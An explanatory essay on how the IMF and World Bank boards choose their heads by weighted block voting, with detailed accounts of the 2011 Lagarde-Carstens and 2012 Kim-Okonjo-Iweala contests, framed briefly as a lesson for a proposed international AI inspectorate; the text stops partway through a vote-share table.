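# Choosing the heads of the IMF and World Bank by weighted vote, and what it implies for an AI inspectorate

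## How the IMF and the World Bank choose their heads

The International Monetary Fund (IMF, or the Fund) and the World Bank (the Bank) are intergovernmental organisations in which a country's votes depend mostly on how much money it has put in. Their executive boards use these unequal votes to choose the head of each institution, which raises the question of how far the largest members control the choice. The same question would arise for an AI inspectorate, a proposed international body that would verify whether states and companies keep an agreement on advanced AI. If votes there depended on money or computing power, the states with the most AI to inspect might end up choosing the chief inspector.

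### The two institutions and the people who run them

The Fund grew out of a conference at Bretton Woods, New Hampshire, in July 1944. Under the *Articles of Agreement of the International Monetary Fund*, its main tasks are to monitor exchange rates and members' economic policies and to lend to members struggling to cover their payments abroad. The Bank, its sister institution, raises money on private capital markets and lends it to developing countries. Some of its loans pay for highways, power plants or health projects, and others go to governments that agree to policy reforms in return, according to *Selecting the World Bank President* (2012), a US Congressional Research Service briefing.

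The Managing Director heads the Fund and the President heads the Bank. Each chairs the executive board, without an ordinary vote, and runs the staff, with the power to hire and dismiss. Chairing the Fund's board is more than ceremonial because most of what the board reads comes from the Managing Director's own management and staff. The Managing Director oversees the policy papers and loan proposals that the board then approves or turns down, and in 2011 supervised about 2,500 people, according to the Congressional Research Service's *International Monetary Fund* (2011). Under both founding treaties, the head and the staff owe their duty to the institution alone, and member governments must not try to influence them in their work.

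Two layers of government representatives rank above the head. Under the IMF's *Articles of Agreement* (2022), each member country appoints one governor, usually its finance minister or central bank head. The governors normally meet once a year. They elect the executive directors and delegate most of their powers to them (IMF, 2024). The directors live in Washington and meet several times a week. The IMF's executive board had 24 directors in 2011 and now has 25, the same number as the World Bank's.

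By treaty, the directors choose the head, and they need no delegation from the governors to do so. The governors, one from each member country, therefore do not vote on the choice, but they set the head's salary and contract terms. The directors consult their home governments before choosing, and some act much more independently of them than others, according to an official history of the IMF.

### The formal rules

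Article XII, section 4 of the IMF treaty and Article V, section 5 of the World Bank's *IBRD Articles of Agreement* are nearly identical. (The IBRD, or International Bank for Reconstruction and Development, is the Bank's original lending arm, and its directors choose the President.) Under both, the executive board selects the head, who may not be a governor or an executive director. The Bank's treaty also excludes alternates, who stand in for the directors. The head may vote on the board only to break a tie, and leaves office whenever the board decides.

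Under the IMF's *By-Laws, Rules and Regulations* (2019) and the World Bank's *By-Laws of the International Bank for Reconstruction and Development*, the head's first contract runs for five years, and the board may renew it for the same period or less. The IMF's governors abolished the Fund's age limit for its head in September 2019, according to the IMF's *Governors Remove Age Limit for the Position of Managing Director* (2019). Older descriptions of the Fund mention the limit, which was 65 on appointment and 70 in office.

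A simple majority of the votes cast is enough to select the head of either institution. Neither treaty's section on the head sets a voting threshold, so the choice falls under a default clause, which lets a majority of the votes cast decide everything that no other provision covers. Dismissal falls under the same clause, so the majority that installed a head can also remove that head before the five-year term ends.

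A candidate needs a majority of the votes cast. Abstentions are not counted, so each one lowers the number of votes needed. The quorum is a majority of the directors, together holding at least half of the total voting power. In theory, directors with little more than a quarter of all votes could choose the head at a thinly attended meeting. Directors are unlikely to miss that meeting, but abstaining is a practical option for a director who represents governments that disagree.

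### How many votes each member has

Each member of the Fund has two kinds of votes. The Fund divides 5.502% of all votes equally among its members as basic votes. Each member also gets one vote for every 100,000 special drawing rights (SDR) of its quota, which is its financial subscription to the Fund. The SDR is the Fund's unit of account and was worth about 1.30 US dollars at the end of 2024, so an extra vote corresponds to roughly 130,000 dollars of subscription.

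The United States and Tuvalu, a Pacific island state, mark the two ends of the scale. The voting table published with the IMF's *Appendix I. International Reserves* (2025) contains each member's total on 30 April 2025. With 191 members, the formula gives each of them about 1,452 basic votes, and subtraction gives the rest:

| Member | Basic votes | Quota-based votes | Total votes | Vote share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
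| United States | 1,452 | 829,942 | 831,394 | 16.49% |
| Tuvalu | 1,452 | 25 | 1,477 | 0.03% |

Nearly all of Tuvalu's votes are basic votes. These votes reduce the ratio between the two countries' totals from about 33,000 to 1 on quotas alone to about 563 to 1, but they make almost no difference to who wins. If every member had the same number of votes, each would hold about 0.52% of the total, around eighteen times Tuvalu's current share.

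The Bank's formula works the same way, with shares of its capital stock in place of quotas. Basic votes make up 5.55% of the total, and each share adds one vote. The United States held 16.05% of the votes on 1 April 2026, according to the World Bank's *United States* page. The Bank adopted this formula in June 2012. Before then each member had a flat 250 basic votes, so basic votes shrank as a proportion of the total whenever members subscribed to more shares, which the fixed percentage now prevents.

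Quotas roughly follow the size of members' economies, but with a long lag. In 2011 the BBC's *How the IMF chooses a new leader* put China's vote share at 3.82%, when China accounted for 13.6% of the world economy at purchasing power parity (adjusted for price differences between countries). Its vote share is now 6.08%. The quota increase that members are considering would keep the distribution of votes as it is, according to the Bretton Woods Committee's *Understanding IMF Quota Reform*. That increase has also been slow to arrive. The IMF's *Extension of the Period for Consent to Increase Quotas* (2026) records that in May 2026 the executive board gave members another six months to consent to it.

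### Why a constituency votes as one block

When the board chooses a head, directors cast these votes, not individual members. In April 2025 seven members of the Fund each had their own director: the United States, Japan, China, Germany, France, the United Kingdom and Saudi Arabia. Nearly all the others shared the remaining 18 directors. A group of countries that shares a director is called a constituency, and its director holds the combined votes of all its members.

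Both treaties require each director to cast all of his or her votes "as a unit". A director cannot split them between candidates, even if the countries in the constituency openly disagree.

Tuvalu's constituency shows how this affects a small member. It has 15 countries and 190,379 votes, or 3.78% of the Fund's total. South Korea has 87,279 of those votes and Australia 67,176. If these two preferred candidate A and the other thirteen countries preferred candidate B, a director who could split the votes would give A 154,455 and B 35,924. But the director cannot split them, so if the director sides with the two big members, A receives all 190,379. The votes of the thirteen countries that preferred B then count for A, and A's lead from the constituency grows from 118,531 votes to 190,379.

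The director does not have to side with the largest members, and might abstain or be persuaded to vote differently. But the smaller countries cannot cast their own votes separately. The Congressional Research Service, citing the development economist Richard Gerster, observes that such countries at the Bank can voice a different opinion in the boardroom but cannot turn it into a vote.

Block voting also makes it harder to add up a candidate's votes by region. Spain (96,807 votes) shares a director with Mexico (90,579), Colombia and several Central American countries. Ireland shares one with Canada and much of the Caribbean, and Poland with Switzerland and several Central Asian states. A European candidate therefore cannot count on the votes of every European country, because some belong to constituencies that might back another candidate. A European director may also cast the votes of countries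 outside Europe.

### A simple majority, and no American veto

The United States can veto certain decisions at the IMF and the World Bank, but not the choice of either institution's head.

Some decisions need a special majority of 85% of the total voting power, so any member with more than 15% can veto them. At the Fund, these include any change in quotas and any change in the number of directors at a regular election. An amendment to the Bank's treaty also needs 85%. The United States is the only country with more than 15%. It holds 16.49% of the votes at the Fund, which leaves 83.51% for everyone else.

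Under a simple majority, the United States cannot block a decision with its 16.49% alone. On the April 2025 figures, the eleven largest directors other than the American one held about 51% of the votes. Together they could elect a candidate over the objection of the United States and all the other directors. Even if the United States won over the largest of the other directors, it would need seven of them to get a candidate past 50%.

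| Decision | Majority needed | Can the United States block it alone? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Selecting or dismissing a head | More than half of votes cast | No |
| Changing quotas at the Fund | 85% of all votes | Yes |
| Amending the Bank's treaty | 85% of all votes | Yes |

American influence is easy to mistake for a formal veto because American objections have sometimes had the same effect. The Congressional Research Service uses the phrase "de facto veto" for the US refusal to accept Europe's first choice to head the Fund in 2000. European governments gave way to political pressure in that case, though nothing in the treaty obliged them to. The difference matters to anyone drawing lessons from these institutions, because a formal blocking share disappears when the voting threshold changes, while the influence of a country that others are reluctant to oppose may well survive.

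The 85% rule affects the selection of heads indirectly. Although the United States cannot block a particular candidate, it can block any change in quotas, and a country would need a larger quota to have more weight when the board chooses the next head.

### Straw polls and consensus

So far this describes a formal vote, but the IMF Independent Evaluation Office, the Fund's internal evaluator, found that the board very seldom takes one. Under the Fund's rules, the chair ordinarily "ascertains the sense of the meeting" without a count, though any director can demand one. The Office also found that the chair steers the discussion towards as wide an agreement as possible.

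The IMF has followed the same published steps to choose its head since 2011. According to the IMF (2024), governors and directors nominate candidates, and if there are more than three, the board cuts the list to three. The board publishes the shortlist, meets the candidates in Washington and then discusses their strengths. It may decide by a majority of votes cast, but its stated aim is consensus.

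Consensus here means that the board announces a decision without a formal vote because no director insists on one, though some may have preferred another candidate. Before the announcement, the directors hold straw polls, which are informal counts of support that show who is ahead and let the board drop weaker candidates. The board has said that it takes the weighted voting system into account when it draws up a shortlist, so in these polls a director with 6% of the votes counts for about twice as much as one with 3%.

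Once a straw poll has shown that a candidate will win, the losing side has little to gain from demanding a formal vote. It would lose anyway, and its directors would be on record as opposing the person who is about to chair their meetings and manage the staff who prepare their governments' loans. This is probably a large part of why the outcome so often looks unanimous from outside. Mayer and Napel (2020), in *Weighted voting on the IMF Managing Director*, similarly treat the publicly announced consensus candidate as the winner of straw votes, and expect the bargaining behind any consensus to reflect how a formal vote would have gone.

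Mayer and Napel also found that the Fund has no published procedure for a vote in which no candidate has a majority. This almost never happens with two candidates but can happen with three. They asked the Fund about it and still found the question open. In their example, candidate A has 28.91% of the votes, B has 40.43% and C has 30.66%. If "majority" just means the most votes, B wins. If the board holds a runoff between the top two, A's supporters decide between B and C, so C could win.

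Mayer and Napel simulated 50 million elections on the 24-member board as it stood after 2018. They gave each director a random ranking of three candidates, independent of everyone else's. A director with no votes would see her favourite win a third of the time by chance. Under the most-votes rule, the American director's favourite won 76% of the time, against 44% for the Japanese director, who had the second-largest vote share, and 36% for the director with the smallest. With a runoff, the American figure fell to 72%.

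Mayer and Napel left out alliances to isolate the effect of the weights, so these numbers are not forecasts. Real directors have allies, and European governments in particular try to agree on a candidate in advance. The result does show that 16.5% of the votes gives the United States much more influence than one might expect when the other votes are scattered among many directors. But even with nobody organised against it, the United States fails to get its first choice about a quarter of the time in their model.

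### The convention

Neither treaty restricts the job by nationality, and under the Fund's own job description, the post is open to nationals of any member country. Yet the Fund's Managing Director has always been a European. The Bank's President has always been an American, except for nine weeks in early 2019 when Kristalina Georgieva, a Bulgarian, was acting President. The reason is an unwritten agreement between the United States and the European countries, here called the convention. Weiss (2019) notes in *A New Director for the International Monetary Fund* that each side has typically backed the other's candidate.

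The convention dates from 1946, when the two institutions were appointing their first heads. The political scientist Miles Kahler's 2001 book on leadership selection, the source for the Congressional Research Service's briefings, gives the best-known account of the American reasoning. The United States was then the only country with capital to spare, and the Bank would have to raise money for its loans on American financial markets, so American officials concluded that an American should head the Bank. Fred Vinson, the US Treasury Secretary, called it "impracticable" to put Americans in charge of both institutions and concluded that the Fund must have a non-American head.

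Vinson's argument explains why an American should run the Bank and why an American should not also run the Fund, but not why the Fund's head should be a European rather than, say, a Canadian or a Brazilian. The Congressional Research Service points to the balance of political and economic power at the end of the Second World War to explain that part of the convention. The Fund's first Managing Director was a Belgian, Camille Gutt, and the United States played a major role in appointing him.

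The financial argument has lapsed because the Bank no longer depends on American capital markets, but the arrangement has come to serve other interests. The Fund created the post of Deputy Managing Director in 1949, and for decades an American nominated by the US Treasury has filled the number-two position. The BBC pointed out in 2011 that if a non-European took the top job at the Fund, other countries could ask why Americans should keep the deputy's post and the presidency of the Bank. The United States has therefore had a reason to support European candidates apart from their merits. At the Bank, the convention has lately met little open resistance. In 2023 no other country put up a candidate against the American nominee, Ajay Banga, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Selecting the World Bank President* (2023).

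## The 2011 contest between Lagarde and Carstens

In 2011, Agustín Carstens, the governor of Mexico's central bank, openly challenged the convention by competing with Christine Lagarde, the French finance minister, to head the Fund. Lagarde won without a formal vote. But many governments had already announced whom they supported, and their vote shares are public, so we can estimate how a vote would have gone.

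### From vacancy to selection

On 14 May 2011 police in New York arrested Dominique Strauss-Kahn, the Fund's Managing Director, on charges of sexually assaulting a hotel maid. He resigned on 18 May, and his American deputy, John Lipsky, took over as acting head. Prosecutors dropped the charges that August. When he was arrested, Strauss-Kahn was on his way to a meeting where European finance ministers approved a $111 billion package from the Fund and the European Union (EU) for Portugal, according to the Congressional Research Service. The ministers were also considering more help for Greece, which had received a $145 billion package a year earlier.

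The board adopted a selection procedure on 20 May. Under the IMF's (2011) timetable, nominations ran from 23 May to 10 June, and the board aimed to choose by 30 June. It would draw up any shortlist "without geographical preferences". The board had also invited nominations on those terms in 2007, but by then Europe's finance ministers had already agreed on Strauss-Kahn.

European governments moved just as quickly this time. The Belgian finance minister expressed interest in the job and Poland's prime minister favoured a former Polish finance minister, but the EU settled on Lagarde within a week of the resignation. By uniting behind one candidate, European governments kept developing countries from having the decisive say they had in 1987. Two Europeans had stayed in that race, and the United States, Japan and several others abstained from the board's straw polls. This left the decision to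 developing countries, which chose the candidate most European governments had not backed.

On 24 May the directors for Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa (the BRICS countries) protested in a joint statement released by the IMF (2011). They argued that choosing the head by nationality "undermines the legitimacy of the Fund" and called on members to abandon the "obsolete unwritten convention". They also quoted a 2007 promise by Jean-Claude Juncker, who chaired the euro-area finance ministers, that "the next managing director will certainly not be a European".

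The five directors wanted the most competent person, regardless of nationality, and someone committed to reforming the Fund, but they didn't name a candidate. Carstens announced his bid the same day, and Lagarde hers the day after.

Only Lagarde and Carstens remained when nominations closed on 10 June, as the IMF (2011) confirmed three days later. Grigori Marchenko, the head of Kazakhstan's central bank, initially had the support of Russia and other former Soviet states but withdrew. The Fund ruled out Stanley Fischer, the governor of the Bank of Israel, according to the Parliamentary Network on the World Bank's *Briefing on the selection process for the IMF Managing Director* (2011).

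Both candidates met the board and individual directors in Washington between 20 and 23 June. Canada and Australia endorsed Carstens on 24 June. China's central bank governor backed Lagarde on 27 June, as did Russia and the United States on 28 June. Later that day the board selected Lagarde "by consensus" (IMF, 2011) for a five-year term starting on 5 July. In *Statement by Agustín Carstens on the Selection*, Carstens (2011) offered Lagarde his full support and asked her to strengthen the Fund's governance.

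### Did the euro crisis call for a European head?

The German chancellor, Angela Merkel, made the best-known case for another European. She accepted that emerging countries had a claim "in the medium term" to lead either the Fund or the Bank. But she thought there was something to be said for a European this time, because the euro was in serious trouble and the Fund was heavily involved in the rescue.

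This had a practical argument behind it. The Fund was lending to Greece, Ireland and Portugal together with other European governments, so every programme needed the agreement of ministers in several capitals, and a head who already knew them might get it faster. At least some on the board seem to have found the argument persuasive. Officials there said that Lagarde's political weight in Europe helped her as fears about Greece grew during June, according to the International Business Times' *Lagarde set to win IMF post as U.S. offers support*.

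Other European politicians gave different reasons. Germany's foreign minister, Guido Westerwelle, said openly that Europeans had an interest in keeping their influence. Hungary's foreign minister denied that the crisis was the reason and argued that the EU had the best experience with the kind of reform the Fund needed.

Edwin Truman, a former US Treasury official, replied that the next head might come from Europe but that there was no reason he or she should. Drawing on his work, the Congressional Research Service noted that the Fund had programmes with 26 countries, six of them in Europe, counting Portugal, and that those six accounted for less than half of its outstanding commitments. The Inter Press Service's *Lagarde Takes Helm of IMF Amidst Multiple Crises* (2011) reported that Martin Wolf of the *Financial Times* had asked whether anyone thought during the Asian financial crisis that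 the Fund needed an Asian head.

Carstens argued that the crisis was a reason not to choose a European. The Latin America News Dispatch quoted him warning of a conflict of interest in which "the borrowers dominate a creditor institution". Taken literally, this is wrong, because the euro-area borrowers, Greece, Ireland and Portugal, together held 1.44% of the Fund's votes.

The charge makes more sense for the euro area as a whole. Germany, France and their neighbours were not borrowing from the Fund, but they were lending to the same three countries and stood to lose a great deal if the rescues failed. A European head would have to negotiate the terms of those rescues with the governments that had put her forward. Steven Dunaway, a former Fund official, told *China Daily* that Lagarde would have to show she would cut off lending to European countries that did not meet their loan conditions.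 The Fund's later conduct in the crisis is a better test of this worry than anything either side said during the campaign.

The BRICS directors had noticed a weakness in Merkel's argument. Her concession applied to a future vacancy, and European officials had made a similar concession about the 2011 vacancy four years earlier.

### Who supported whom

Global Memo (2011), a website that followed the race, collected dated statements from governments and listed each member's share of the votes. Its figures for the larger members match an IMF table from November 2010 to within a tenth of a percentage point. These figures reflect a quota reform that took effect only in March 2011, according to the IMF's *Informe Anual 2011* (2011).

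The table below groups members by the position they had taken when the board met on 28 June. The group totals are sums of Global Memo's figures.

| Members | Vote share (%) | Position | Evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU members except Spain | 29.38 | Lagarde | EU agreement in May and many ministers' statements |
| United States | 16.80 | Lagarde | Treasury Secretary's statement, 28 June |
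| China | 3.82 | Lagarde | Central bank governor, 27 June |
| Russia | 2.40 | Lagarde | Finance minister, 28 June |
| Saudi Arabia and South Korea | 4.18 | Lagarde | Press reports |
| Norway, Indonesia, Egypt and twelve others | 3.95 | Lagarde | Mostly officials' statements |
| Mexico and thirteen other Latin American countries | 4.13 | Carstens | Governments' statements |
| Canada | 2.57 | Carstens | Joint statement with Australia, 24 June |
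| Australia | 1.32 | Carstens | Joint statement with Canada |
| Spain | 1.63 | Carstens, though it preferred Lagarde | Economy minister, 31 May |
| Japan | 6.25 | Undeclared | Foreign ministry called its position "open" |
| India | 2.35 | Undeclared | Lagarde reported "appreciation" but no endorsement |
| Brazil | 1.72 | Undeclared | Conflicting press reports |
| South Africa | 0.77 | Undeclared | Had called for a head from the developing world |
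| All other members | about 18.7 | Mostly undeclared | |

Some of these positions are much better documented than others. Canada and Australia published their reasons, praising both candidates but choosing Carstens for his experience at the Fund, in Mexico's finance ministry and at its central bank (Department of Finance Canada, 2011). The evidence that Saudi Arabia supported Lagarde is a single line in the International Business Times.

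Brazil's position is the hardest to establish. In May an unnamed official said that Brazil would support Lagarde privately and in return would press for her to serve only until the end of 2012, when Strauss-Kahn's term would have ended. On 22 June Brazil's director at the Fund suggested that the country might back Carstens. After the selection, *Lagarde confirmed as IMF head* (Gibson, 2011) listed Brazil among Lagarde's supporters, while the International Business Times had described it as quiet about its choice. Brazil may have leaned towards Lagarde throughout and kept open the option of backing Carstens as a bargaining tool, but no public statement confirms this or rules it out.

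Lists of supporters from the time also need careful reading. The Parliamentary Network's briefing of 20 June listed Hillary Clinton, the US Secretary of State, as a public supporter of Lagarde. But in the remark Global Memo recorded, Clinton had only welcomed well-qualified women as heads of major organisations. The US Treasury was still refusing to name its choice on the evening of 27 June.

The same caution applies to the decision itself. Gibson reported that the board had "voted overwhelmingly" for Lagarde, but the IMF announced that the decision was by consensus and gave no vote count. The announcement did not include anything Japan's or India's director may have said in the boardroom.

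### How close Lagarde was to a majority

The 27 EU members held 31.0% of the votes and the United States held 16.8%, for a total of 47.8%. Even together, the two parties to the convention needed a small share of other members' votes to reach a majority.

Press estimates of Europe's voting weight varied considerably. Chen (2011), in *Support and suggestions for lagarde*, put it at 32%, close to the EU's total. The International Business Times put it at around 40%, probably because it included other countries whose votes European directors cast. For example, the Belgian director's constituency held 5.14% of all votes in April 2009, and Turkey, Belarus and Kazakhstan supplied nearly a fifth of its votes, according to the IMF's *Executive Directors and voting power* (2009).

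Inter Press Service reported that Lagarde had the support of countries with 40% of the votes before the board met. The figures in the table are similar. Her declared supporters other than China, Russia and the United States held 37.5% of the votes. China's endorsement raised this to 41.3%, Russia's to 43.7% and the United States' to 60.5%.

Lagarde would have won even if the United States had abstained, although its support gave her a majority of the total votes. A candidate needs only a majority of the votes cast. The other members held 83.2% of the votes, so anything above 41.6% would have been enough. Lagarde would have had slightly more than that even if every undeclared country had voted for Carstens, which was very unlikely.

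Carstens had about 9.7% of the vote, counting Spain. With active American support he would have reached 26.5%, but he would still have needed roughly four fifths of the undeclared countries' votes. That seems out of reach without a collapse in Lagarde's support.

These totals treat each country as if it voted separately. But the directors would have cast countries' votes in blocks, which could have shifted the totals by a few percentage points.

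### Votes that would have counted for the other candidate

Spain is the clearest example of how block voting worked. On 31 May its economy minister, Elena Salgado, called Lagarde an excellent candidate and said Spain wanted her to get the job. But Spain shared a director with Mexico, Venezuela and several Central American countries. City A.M.'s *Spain would back Carstens for IMF* reported that Salgado called the seat "indivisible", so Spain would have to support Carstens.

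The treaty's rule on block voting did not by itself require Spain to back Carstens, because it leaves open which candidate gets the block's votes. Expatica's *Spain 'obliged' to back Carstens as IMF chief over Lagarde* reports that the countries in the group had agreed to support any candidate one of them put forward. Spain had to comply even though it held 35% of the group's votes, more than Mexico did.

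Spain had 1.63% of the Fund's votes, which was 35% of its block's total, so the block had about 4.7%. The director for Mexico and Spain would have cast all of that for Carstens, while the Latin American members alone would have given him about 3%.

Ireland was in a similar position. Its finance minister, Michael Noonan, spoke warmly of Lagarde, and its prime minister wanted a European in charge. But Ireland shared a director with Canada and much of the Caribbean, as it still does, and Canada, which had nearly five times as many votes as Ireland, supported Carstens. In a formal vote, Ireland's 0.53% of the votes would almost certainly have gone to Carstens, even though Ireland was one of the euro-area borrowers he had warned about.

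Spain and Ireland together held 2.16% of the votes. Moving their votes from Lagarde to Carstens would have cut her lead by 4.32 percentage points, since he would have gained every vote she lost.

But block voting also hurt Carstens in his own region. Colombia was the first major Latin American country to endorse him, and Panama and the Dominican Republic also backed him, but all three shared a Brazilian director with Brazil (IMF 2010). Peru, Bolivia, Paraguay and Uruguay supported him too, but they were in a constituency with Argentina, which had not declared. These seven countries held more than a quarter of the votes of the fourteen Latin American countries that supported him. If the Brazilian and Argentine directors had sided with Lagarde, all those votes would have counted for her.

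Australia's endorsement was also worth less than it appeared, because Australia shared a director with South Korea and New Zealand. New Zealand's prime minister had called Lagarde "super impressive", and press reports put South Korea in her camp. South Korea and New Zealand together had 1.76% of the votes, more than Australia's 1.32%. No public record shows what their director would have done, and abstaining might have been the easiest choice.

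On a cautious count, Carstens could rely on Mexico's and Canada's blocks, which together had a little over 8% of the votes. If he had also won Australia's, Brazil's and Argentina's blocks, he would have had about 16.5%, slightly less than the United States alone.

### Why the BRICS countries did not unite behind Carstens

The BRICS directors agreed that the convention should end, but their governments didn't agree on who should get the job. In the days after Strauss-Kahn's resignation, Russia supported Marchenko, while South Africa's finance minister wanted his predecessor, Trevor Manuel. Indian newspapers discussed Montek Singh Ahluwalia, a senior economic adviser to the Indian government, as a possible candidate, and a Communist Party newspaper in Beijing suggested someone from China. Some analysts cited by the Congressional Research Service thought the shared demand for a non-European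 concealed such divisions.

A former US official argued at the time that Lagarde could be stopped only if the BRICS countries quickly agreed on a candidate and forced the United States and Europe to respond. The five countries held 11.1% of the votes, or 20.7% together with Carstens's declared supporters. Uniting would have made a strong political point, but they could not have won a vote without support from the United States or Europe.

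Many of those who disliked the convention expected it to hold. On 17 May, the day before Strauss-Kahn resigned, a Brazilian official told Reuters that Brazil would not press for an emerging-market candidate because Europe would probably keep its "stranglehold" on the post. Two days later a Canadian official predicted that a European would get the job, even though Canada wanted a choice based on merit. The International Business Times reported that some potential candidates from emerging economies stayed out because they did not think they had a fair chance.

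The expectation that Lagarde would win could be self-fulfilling, because a government that held it had little reason to risk losing goodwill by opposing her, and its silence made her victory more likely. This may explain much of the BRICS countries' behaviour, although some of them may simply have preferred her, and the two explanations are hard to separate.

There were reasons to prefer Lagarde. Carstens presented himself as a champion of emerging markets, but not everyone agreed. Kevin Gallagher, a professor of international relations at Boston University, told Inter Press Service that Carstens would have been a poor choice because he believed in the same kind of unregulated global finance that had caused the financial crisis. Brazilian officials gave a more tactical reason in private, saying that Lagarde had more clout than Carstens to push through reforms of the Fund.

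During her campaign, Lagarde called support from China, Brazil and India "an absolute necessity", visited all three, and promised to work for reforms that would give emerging economies more influence. The Fund's members had already agreed to one such reform in December 2010, which would change quotas and the make-up of the board in favour of emerging economies, but it had not yet taken effect. The BRICS directors had also asked for more people from emerging and developing countries in the Fund's management, which a new Managing Director could influence directly.

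Brazil asked for a short term, but the board gave Lagarde the full five years. China and Russia waited until the last two days to endorse her. By then she was almost certain to win, so they were probably preparing to work with her rather than trying to decide the contest.

Lagarde did take up the quota reform. In her first message as Managing Director, in the 2011 annual report, she wrote that the Fund was working with its members to put the 2010 changes into effect as soon as possible. But the United States could still block any change in quotas. The new quotas came into force in January 2016, as Mayer and Napel note, four and a half years after the emerging powers had let her candidacy go through.

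## The 2012 contest between Kim and Okonjo-Iweala

Less than ten months after the Fund selected Lagarde, the World Bank's board had to choose a new President. Jim Yong Kim, the American nominee, was a doctor and the president of Dartmouth College. His main rival, Ngozi Okonjo-Iweala, was Nigeria's finance minister and a former Managing Director of the Bank, a post just below President. Kim won with the support of the United States, Western Europe and Japan, which together held a narrow majority of the votes.

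### The first challenge to an American nominee

Most of the Bank's eleven American Presidents before Kim had been bankers or senior US officials. No other country had formally challenged any of the American nominees, according to the Congressional Research Service. The World Bank (2012) confirmed that its 2012 selection was the first with more than one nominee.

The 2012 selection was contested partly because the Bank had a new procedure. In 2000 the Fund and the Bank set up working groups on how to select their heads. The directors endorsed the groups' draft report in April 2001 but never formally put it into practice. From 2008 the Development Committee, a group of ministers that advises both institutions, called for an open, merit-based selection at the Bank. In 2009 the leaders of the G20, a group of the largest economies, called for the same at all international institutions. In 2011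 the Bank's board adopted a procedure that set out qualifications, a nomination period and interviews, and allowed any director or governor to propose a national of any member country.

None of this changed who held the votes, but a government with a candidate now had a deadline and could expect the board to publish the candidate's name and conduct an interview. The political mood had also changed after the BRICS countries' protest over the Fund the year before. At a summit in Delhi on 29 March 2012, their leaders welcomed the candidates from the developing world but did not choose between them.

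### From the call for nominations to the decision

On 17 February 2012 the World Bank (2012) announced that its President, Robert Zoellick, would leave when his term ended on 30 June, and opened the selection of his successor. His departure had been an open secret for more than a month, according to Devpolicy's *Wanted* (2012).

The World Bank (2012) named three nominees on 23 March, the day nominations closed. President Obama had put forward Kim only hours before the deadline. Agence France-Presse's *Ex-World Bank managers back Nigerian for president* (2012) reported that Okonjo-Iweala launched her candidacy in Pretoria the same day, alongside ministers from South Africa and Angola. South Africa formally nominated her. The third nominee was José Antonio Ocampo, a former Colombian finance minister. Brazil nominated him at the request of the Dominican Republic, according to Inter Press Service's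 *U.S.'s Kim Prevails in First World Bank President Contest* (2012).

Kim went on a "listening tour" of important member countries, accompanied by senior US Treasury officials. Okonjo-Iweala and Ocampo spoke at public forums in Washington organised by the think tank Center for Global Development and the *Washington Post*, but Kim did not take part. The board interviewed all three candidates in the week before its decision but published only their opening statements.

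Ocampo withdrew and endorsed Okonjo-Iweala a few days before the board met. In CNNMoney's *Kim named World Bank president* (2012), he complained that a contest on merit was turning into a "political-oriented exercise". His withdrawal removed one obstacle by leaving Okonjo-Iweala as Kim's only challenger. The Congressional Research Service had warned in March that Latin American and African directors might split between the two non-American candidates. Weaver, a political scientist at the University of Texas, had expected a real race only if the developing countries on the board united behind one candidate.

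On 16 April the board selected Kim for a five-year term starting on 1 July. Shortly before the meeting, Okonjo-Iweala had told reporters in Nigeria that the choice would be decided by "political weight and shares", and that the United States would therefore get the post.

### How the candidates compared

The board's 2011 procedure listed five criteria: a record of leadership; experience managing large organisations with international exposure, and familiarity with the public sector; a clear vision of the Bank's mission; commitment to multilateral cooperation; and diplomatic communication skills, impartiality and objectivity. The first two are easiest to compare from the candidates' careers.

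| Candidate | Record of leadership | Large international organisations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Kim | President of Dartmouth College; co-founder of Partners In Health, a medical charity | Directed the HIV/AIDS department of the World Health Organization |
| Okonjo-Iweala | Nigeria's finance minister twice and its foreign minister once | Managing Director at the World Bank, 2007–2011 |
| Ocampo | Headed Colombia's finance, agriculture and planning ministries | UN Under-Secretary-General for Economic and Social Affairs |

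Okonjo-Iweala looks strongest on these two criteria, because she had helped to run the World Bank and had run the finance ministry of a large developing country. Ocampo also had more experience of government than Kim. The other three criteria depend much more on how the candidates did in their private interviews. Outsiders had even less to judge Kim on, because he did not take part in the public forums.

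The list did not include expertise in development, which critics found strange for a development bank. That criterion would have helped Kim, who had spent much of his career working on health in poor countries. Obama made this experience his main argument for the nomination, saying it was time for "a development professional" to lead the Bank.

Okonjo-Iweala had the most prominent support from people who knew the job. On 4 April, 39 former Bank managers and economists sent the board an open letter endorsing her. Lobe's *World Bank Race Heats Up* (2012) reported that they expected her to "hit the ground running". According to DW's *African at the World Bank?* (2012), they also emphasised that she had seen development as a minister and from every level of the Bank's hierarchy. The signatories included Mustapha Nabli, the governor of Tunisia's central bank, and Jean-Michel Severino, a former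 head of France's development agency. They were well placed to judge her, though some were her former colleagues.

The economist Uri Dadush, another signatory, made the case for Okonjo-Iweala on CNN (Dadush, 2012, *The World Bank Head Hunt*). After the decision, he said on the BBC that the process had been far from competitive and that he and many other development professionals had preferred her (Dadush, 2012).

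Ocampo's support came mostly from academic economists. More than a hundred of them endorsed him in a letter to the Bank's governors, according to Third World Network's *More than 100 economists endorse Jose Antonio Ocampo* (2012). Many of his supporters opposed the free-market policies that the Bank had promoted for most of the previous three decades, so Okonjo-Iweala's long career there probably appealed to them less. Kevin Gallagher, who had criticised Carstens the year before, also argued for Ocampo.

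Kim's critics focused on his lack of experience in finance. Reuters' *World Bank Picks New President* (2012) reported that some development experts doubted he could help middle-income countries, which increasingly wanted new ways to finance their development. Jo Marie Griesgraber, head of the campaign group New Rules for Global Finance, called him "a very good man" but worried about his management abilities.

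Kim's supporters thought the Bank needed a President from outside finance. Amanda Lugg of the health campaign group Health GAP hoped he would challenge the Bank's thinking on austerity and privatisation. The economist Jeffrey Sachs, who had been campaigning for the job himself, endorsed Kim soon after the nomination. In *An interesting choice*, Dembowski considered Kim the politically expedient pick and thought Okonjo-Iweala would have been a formidable President, but he also thought the decision made more sense than it seemed.

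Elizabeth Stuart, a spokeswoman for the anti-poverty charity Oxfam, called Kim an excellent choice but said that without fair competition nobody would know whether he was the best candidate. The Conversation's *Three card trick* cited early news reports that American representatives had stopped the board from discussing the candidates' merits after the interviews. These reports are second-hand, but if they are right, the five criteria had little influence on the final choice.

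### How close the United States, Europe and Japan were to half

In March 2012, the Congressional Research Service published vote shares for the IBRD, the World Bank's main lending arm. The table below compares them with the Bank's own figures for 30 June 2011, from its *Statement of Subscriptions to Capital Stock and Voting Power* (2011). The EU figure in the last column is the sum of the 27 members' votes.

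| Members | Congressional Research Service (%) | Bank's table, June 2011 (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| United States | 16.38 | 16.05 |
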